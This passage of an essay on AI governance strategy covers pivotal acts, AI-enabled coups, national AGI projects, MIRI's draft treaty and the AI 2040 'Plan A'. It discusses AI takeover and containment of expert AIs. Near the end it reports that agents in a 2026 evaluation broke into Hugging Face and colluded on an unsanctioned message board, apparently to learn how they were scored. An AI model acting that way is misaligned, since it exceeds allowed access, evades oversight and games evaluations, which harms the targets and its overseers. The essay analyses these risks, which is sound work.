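Research on AI and coups makes the promise look even weaker. Ordinary coups need soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing their work. They worried about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into a model, and a few people having sole access to the most dangerous abilities. The last concern applies to Soares's group, whatever its intentions. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that power could also concentrate gradually, as AI weakened people's understanding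 of events and economic inequality grew.

One reader of the coup research suggested, as a consolation, that alignment would seem to be working if an AI seized a country and gave it to the person who had ordered the coup. Another reader replied that anyone attempting this would have to trust the AI to take power and could not easily have people control it at the same time, so a misaligned AI could very easily keep what it took. A well-meaning group in a hurry would face the same risk, because it would have just as few people to check its AI.

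An AI could constrain an actor seeking such power by refusing to take part. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and the actors work openly.

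A model that reliably followed this rule would probably refuse to take even the first step of a lab's secret pivotal act, so the rule would block Soares's plan as well as the plots of would-be dictators. But a developer who no longer wanted to be bound by the rule could train another model without it.

### A country in place of a lab

A government might seem better suited than a company to hold such power, because it already has laws, voters and an army. Barnett and Scher (2025), both on MIRI's technical governance team, examine this version as the "US National Project" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In their scenario, the American government takes increasing control of AI development at home and holds other countries back, for example by restricting chip exports. It then races to build AI far smarter than human experts and turns the lead into a decisive military advantage, which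 it uses to reduce AI risks from abroad and perhaps to impose American values.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known cases for a lead of this kind in 2024. They expected powerful AI soon and thought it would decide who dominates militarily. They argued that if democracies held back, an autocracy could get there first and make its rule permanent. Aschenbrenner added that a lead helps with safety, since a country that is years ahead, unlike one that is only weeks ahead, can spend some of that time on alignment. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, a much broader actor than a single country, to hold the lead and to offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined.

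Barnett and Scher grant part of this. A central project could apply safeguards everywhere at once and would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so they rate the risk of misuse as low. It would also leave the government fewer developers to deal with if it later decided to stop. They suggest making the project less dangerous by aiming at one specific strategic capability and keeping the AI no smarter than that requires.

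They still reject it, and rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of bad lock-in as high. They list seven ways for it to fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race leads to war, or to sabotage by both sides.
4. Progress runs out of chips or ideas.
5. The AI is misaligned, because alignment is hard or because the project is rushed.
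6. Superintelligence brings no decisive advantage, for instance because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation.
7. Government fails, through a power grab or because leaders fear abuses too much to use the AI at all.

Any one of these seven dangers would make the project fail. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 48%, and at 80% each it would be 21%. Barnett and Scher give no such figures, and the dangers are surely not independent. The fifth weighs most against the argument from safety, because a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and the fear of a rival that justified the project is also a reason not to slow down.

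MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, from 2026, goes further. Even if the United States won the race and used superintelligence to exert power over other countries, the result would not be stable, because the models "would immediately or eventually end up with the power". This depends on alignment remaining unsolved. For someone who expects the project to solve it, the danger shifts to the people in charge, and Barnett and Scher leave open what recourse others would have if a party with sole control of AI broke its agreements. They mention deterrence and procedures that need several parties' consent. The second would be a real restraint, but a government that has to ask other key-holders is no longer acting alone. (The international halt that they prefer does not escape the problem entirely, and they rate its risk of bad lock-in as medium.)

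Rivals might stop the project before it gets that far. A state that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore predicts that other states would disable any such project first, using corrupted insiders, hackers or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that the threat alone may deter a bid for monopoly. A promise to hand over power later would not remove either fear, because rivals could not verify it.

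It is less clear whether the standoff would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere with them.

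### The danger of many hands

Keeping such power from any one actor is also risky, and Herd's post is mainly about this risk. He assumes that developers solve alignment only in the sense that AGIs obey their owners. If AI improves fairly slowly, no early AGI can simply melt the world's GPUs. It would have to hack rival projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Its owners may not dare to try. If they don't, more and more people come to own AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody tells one to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and come back when it can win.

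Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a constantly growing number of players. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, and a single attack is enough to cause disaster. The chance of no attack in twenty years is about 82% with one owner, 37% with five and 0.004% with fifty. These figures are invented and ignore deterrence. They also understate the danger from a single owner, who can oppress everyone without attacking first.

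One commenter argued that it is contradictory to claim both that whoever attacks first wins and that a pivotal act is too hard, because an attacker can't win without being able to stop others from building AGIs. The reply was that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent AGI owners put it off and the worst owner may be the one who carries it out. Some doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology, while others expected every owner's AGI to warn that a winner-takes-all contest would end in disaster and to look for a way to cooperate.

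Eli Tyre, who reached a conclusion similar to Herd's, explains in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* what it depends on. Attack has to beat defence, and superior intelligence has to matter more than superior resources. The conclusion also depends on the material resources needed to start an attack. Tyre thinks the conditions for a pre-emptive pivotal act probably hold, but says that if they do not, and the leading projects stay close together, the argument fails as stated.

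Herd's argument favours few owners, though not necessarily one. He thinks humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of governments each controlling a superintelligence, just as it has so far survived nine nuclear powers. He hopes the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a global moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. They would then use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values, and put that one in charge before somebody worse took control. His plan, like Soares's, depends on the people who hold the power giving it up.

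## Stopping by treaty: the MIRI agreement and AI 2040

Herd's moratorium begins with people who already have a superhuman AGI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop everyone before anyone builds one. "AGI Ruin" allowed only one exception, a worldwide halt, and in 2023 MIRI reorganised to pursue one.

In its strategy update for 2024, MIRI said it still thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But policymakers had been discussing extinction more seriously since the release of ChatGPT, and an international halt looked more achievable. MIRI hoped for a new megaproject "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", which is also the purpose of a pivotal act, but this project would not involve AGI. According to a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humans at their current level of intelligence should not try to align AGI. They would rather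 enhance human minds first, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. The Decoder reported their call for a global shutdown in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. In the same article, Yudkowsky compared the danger to rocks falling off cliffs, which no recent discovery in physics has put in doubt. MIRI was still campaigning for a halt in June 2026, when its *Announcing* (2026) mentioned an op-ed asking the US government to lead the coordination.

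Neither man seems to have retracted their 2022 argument, and they hardly need to, since it allowed for a halt. But their practical advice has nearly reversed. They once recommended using a powerful AI to stop other builders, and now recommend that nobody build one.

A treaty that worked could still be a pivotal act under Arbital's definition, which does not specify who acts or with what tools. Critch would call it a pivotal process. The treaty would have to last, though, because if it collapsed after ten years and nobody had used the time, it would only have been a delay.

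### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, drafted such a treaty in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They start with the United States and China because neither can usefully stop alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

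The draft controls chips because they are much easier to count than software. It measures clusters of chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
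| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must move it to a monitored site |

The ban is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many.

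A rough calculation shows how the two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a standard training format, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so someone with a legal cluster in a basement could easily evade monitoring. But they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

The developer of a monitored run reports its code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. A technical body monitors the run and can pause it. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, governs that body by unanimous consent. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and the others may use that year to make sure it does not keep the means to build a superintelligence. A government that had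 already decided to build one would have good reason to leave without giving notice.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, costs industry money, ends America's technological lead, may leak secrets through inspections and opens some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI therefore suggests starting small. The two governments would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open communication channels between senior officials and tell each other about large training runs, and then negotiate limits.

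### Who may use force

If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build a superintelligence, signatories may freeze assets, restrict trade, refuse visas or go to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after everything else has failed, they may launch a narrow cyber or military attack on the project. They must limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and stop when the project stops. The Executive Council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

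This answers many of Critch's objections to pivotal acts. No lab has to recruit people willing to attack its rivals, and no AGI plans the raid. Everybody knows the rules beforehand, and the signatories have agreed to them.

For a country that never signed, the difference is smaller. Bombing a data centre is force by Critch's definition, whoever authorises it. Critch also thought an institution with no competitors to eliminate should hold the off switch, but the United States and China have more AI competitors than anyone. Their council requires unanimity, so either could block a finding against itself. If one of them cheated, the other would have to decide alone whether to strike, much as in the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

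In 2022, Yudkowsky asked Critch who would monitor every computer and what violence they would use on countries that refused. These were good questions. Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has now given answers, which include a lot of monitoring and some use of violence.

### Why a fixed cap wears out

A limit on FLOP restricts how much computing goes into a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. After three years at that rate, a run at the cap would achieve what takes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as much computing today, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Slower growth makes a very large difference:

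| Growth in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Twofold a year | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% a year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

(Nobody should take the top right-hand figure literally, since no one knows whether efficiency can grow that far.)

The technical body could keep lowering the cap, but offsetting three years of sixfold annual growth would require a cap of about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where monitoring starts. A legal cluster of sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a week. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, and inspectors would soon be looking for chips in ordinary homes and offices.

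Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the cap will become more capable, "potentially much more", so the draft also restricts research. Signatories would control or ban work on more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread over many sites, while allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Interviews and whistleblowers would help inspectors find violations. One precedent for restricting research is a 1946 American law that made some nuclear knowledge secret from the moment anyone discovered it.

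The restrictions would not have to be perfect, because the cap would already prevent the large experiments that much efficiency research needs. But they are the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a researcher can have a good idea without using chips or any other equipment that inspectors could count.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, starts with a similar deal, but AI continues to advance under it. The forecasting group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the new scenario, "Plan A", in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

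Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, describes the machinery in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and take joint control of new ones at the few factories that make them. The authors think this would find 98.5% of existing chips.
2. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can audit the other.
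3. Companies train new models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AIs about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other companies' AIs watch them.
5. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, the AIs receive final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments go on making policy.

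The fourth step asks AIs to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky told Ngo was among the most dangerous requests possible. According to Plan A, the AIs need not be trustworthy at first because they cannot escape. Their connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan keeps AI capabilities below that level. It is less certain whether they would contain a billion AI experts. If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

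In *AI 2040*, who would control an aligned AI is almost as great a concern. If the race continues and somehow goes well, *AI 2040* predicts that a tiny group, possibly one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Its main safeguard is openness. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Outsiders could then check which values a company was giving its models, and other companies could catch up. Customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator to capture. But Washington and Beijing would still set the ceiling, and Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

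Kokotajlo explained a further safeguard in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July. Chips pile up during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, everyone would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the other's new chips, either through kill switches or by placing data centres where a strike would kill nobody and not start a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

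They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance that it would still end in total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

### The plans they rejected

AI 2040 compares Plan A with four alternatives. In most of them, the race continues and safety depends on how the leading country or company uses its lead. The authors expect whoever wins to have only a small lead and not want to slow down for safety. The fourth alternative, Plan S, is a much longer halt, closer to what MIRI wants.

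Alexander prefers Plan A to a halt of many decades mainly because treaties fail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. He also worries about the missing 1.5% of chips. AI 2040 calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and the treaty should have achieved its purpose by then. Other dangers that aligned AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime.

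One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan asked why governments with that much political will would not go further and dismantle the supply chain. They could destroy many existing GPUs, the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and disperse the engineers. The critic thought that if the deal later collapsed, companies would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, giving governments time to revive the deal.

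This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of burning all GPUs, except that the owners' own governments would destroy them. It also avoids the main objection to his version, that angry governments would immediately rebuild. One of the authors replied that it might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would matter far more in a world with hardly any other GPUs. The critic answered that chips wear out in about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that even a very clever AI could do little without robots and factories. They did not reach agreement. The critic's case seems stronger if both governments are sincere, but the secret project is a serious threat if one is not.

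The same critic doubted that governments could slow research on algorithms by regulating it. In the critic's imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a training method that makes its AI feel smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has raised the matter with India, three other companies have copied the method. The critic thought such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. Kokotajlo's group, however, does count on regulation to slow this research. Romeo Dean, another of the group's authors, conceded in a podcast that openness alone would not slow it enough.

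Another critic thought openness was harmful because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted a ban on sharing such discoveries, with American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Someone else pointed out that both governments, the two parties most able to exploit the algorithm, would then know it and could each run it in secret.

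A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the simpler problem that China might sign and cheat, because slowing America down would be a gain even if the secret project failed. The authors think such a project has less than a 10% chance of victory in their scenario, but that does not answer the reader's point that China would gain from signing. Alexander openly lists that benefit as a reason to expect China to agree, since a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. This also makes the Chinese government easier to persuade than the American one.

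### How a halt ends

Supporters of Plan A object that the MIRI draft has no exit plan, and that a thirty-year pause followed by a sudden rush to superintelligence would be worse than steady progress. Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that can change the rules, and that people who can stop AI development deliberately can also restart it slowly. They add that Plan A does not have much more of an exit plan.

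That is partly fair. Plan A at least specifies who will do the alignment research and what they must show before the ceiling rises, whereas the MIRI draft leaves both to the council. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, which one reader thought Plan A had neglected. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years, because most parents would not want enhanced children until a first generation had grown up. He also pointed out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

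The choice between the two plans depends on which is more fragile, a treaty that must last for generations or data centres that must keep expert AIs contained for several years. Someone who believes alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky does will probably choose the treaty, because expert AIs might produce research that is convincing but wrong.

### Evidence from 2026

Both plans need governments to act, which again raises the question of whether frightening evidence would win over outsiders, as Critch hoped and Wentworth doubted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They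 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

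Amodei opposes a general pause, and his wait is far shorter than the decade in Plan A. Kokotajlo had already said in July that three months was nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert AIs, and that a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone. Repeated waits would add up to more time for alignment, but only if labs used them for safety research.

Critch can point to the many people who now want a slowdown, including some who profit from the race. But most of them work in AI, and he was counting on influential, neutral people. The best example of an outsider acting is California, which sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times. The federal response fits Wentworth's view better. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".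 A letter, an essay and a lawsuit do not bind China, or even most American companies. If METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months held, the length of task that AIs could complete more than doubled between the break-in and early December.

It has been less than five months, and arms-control treaties usually take years. Alexander hopes for a global pause but thinks its supporters have become careless about the possibility of failure. He recalls in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023, people in AI safety mostly expected the race to continue and prepared for that. Now some argue that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do. He wants those companies to keep their lead and, if no treaty arrives, to pause together for as long as that lead lasts. They would spend those months on alignment, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before less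 careful companies overtake them.
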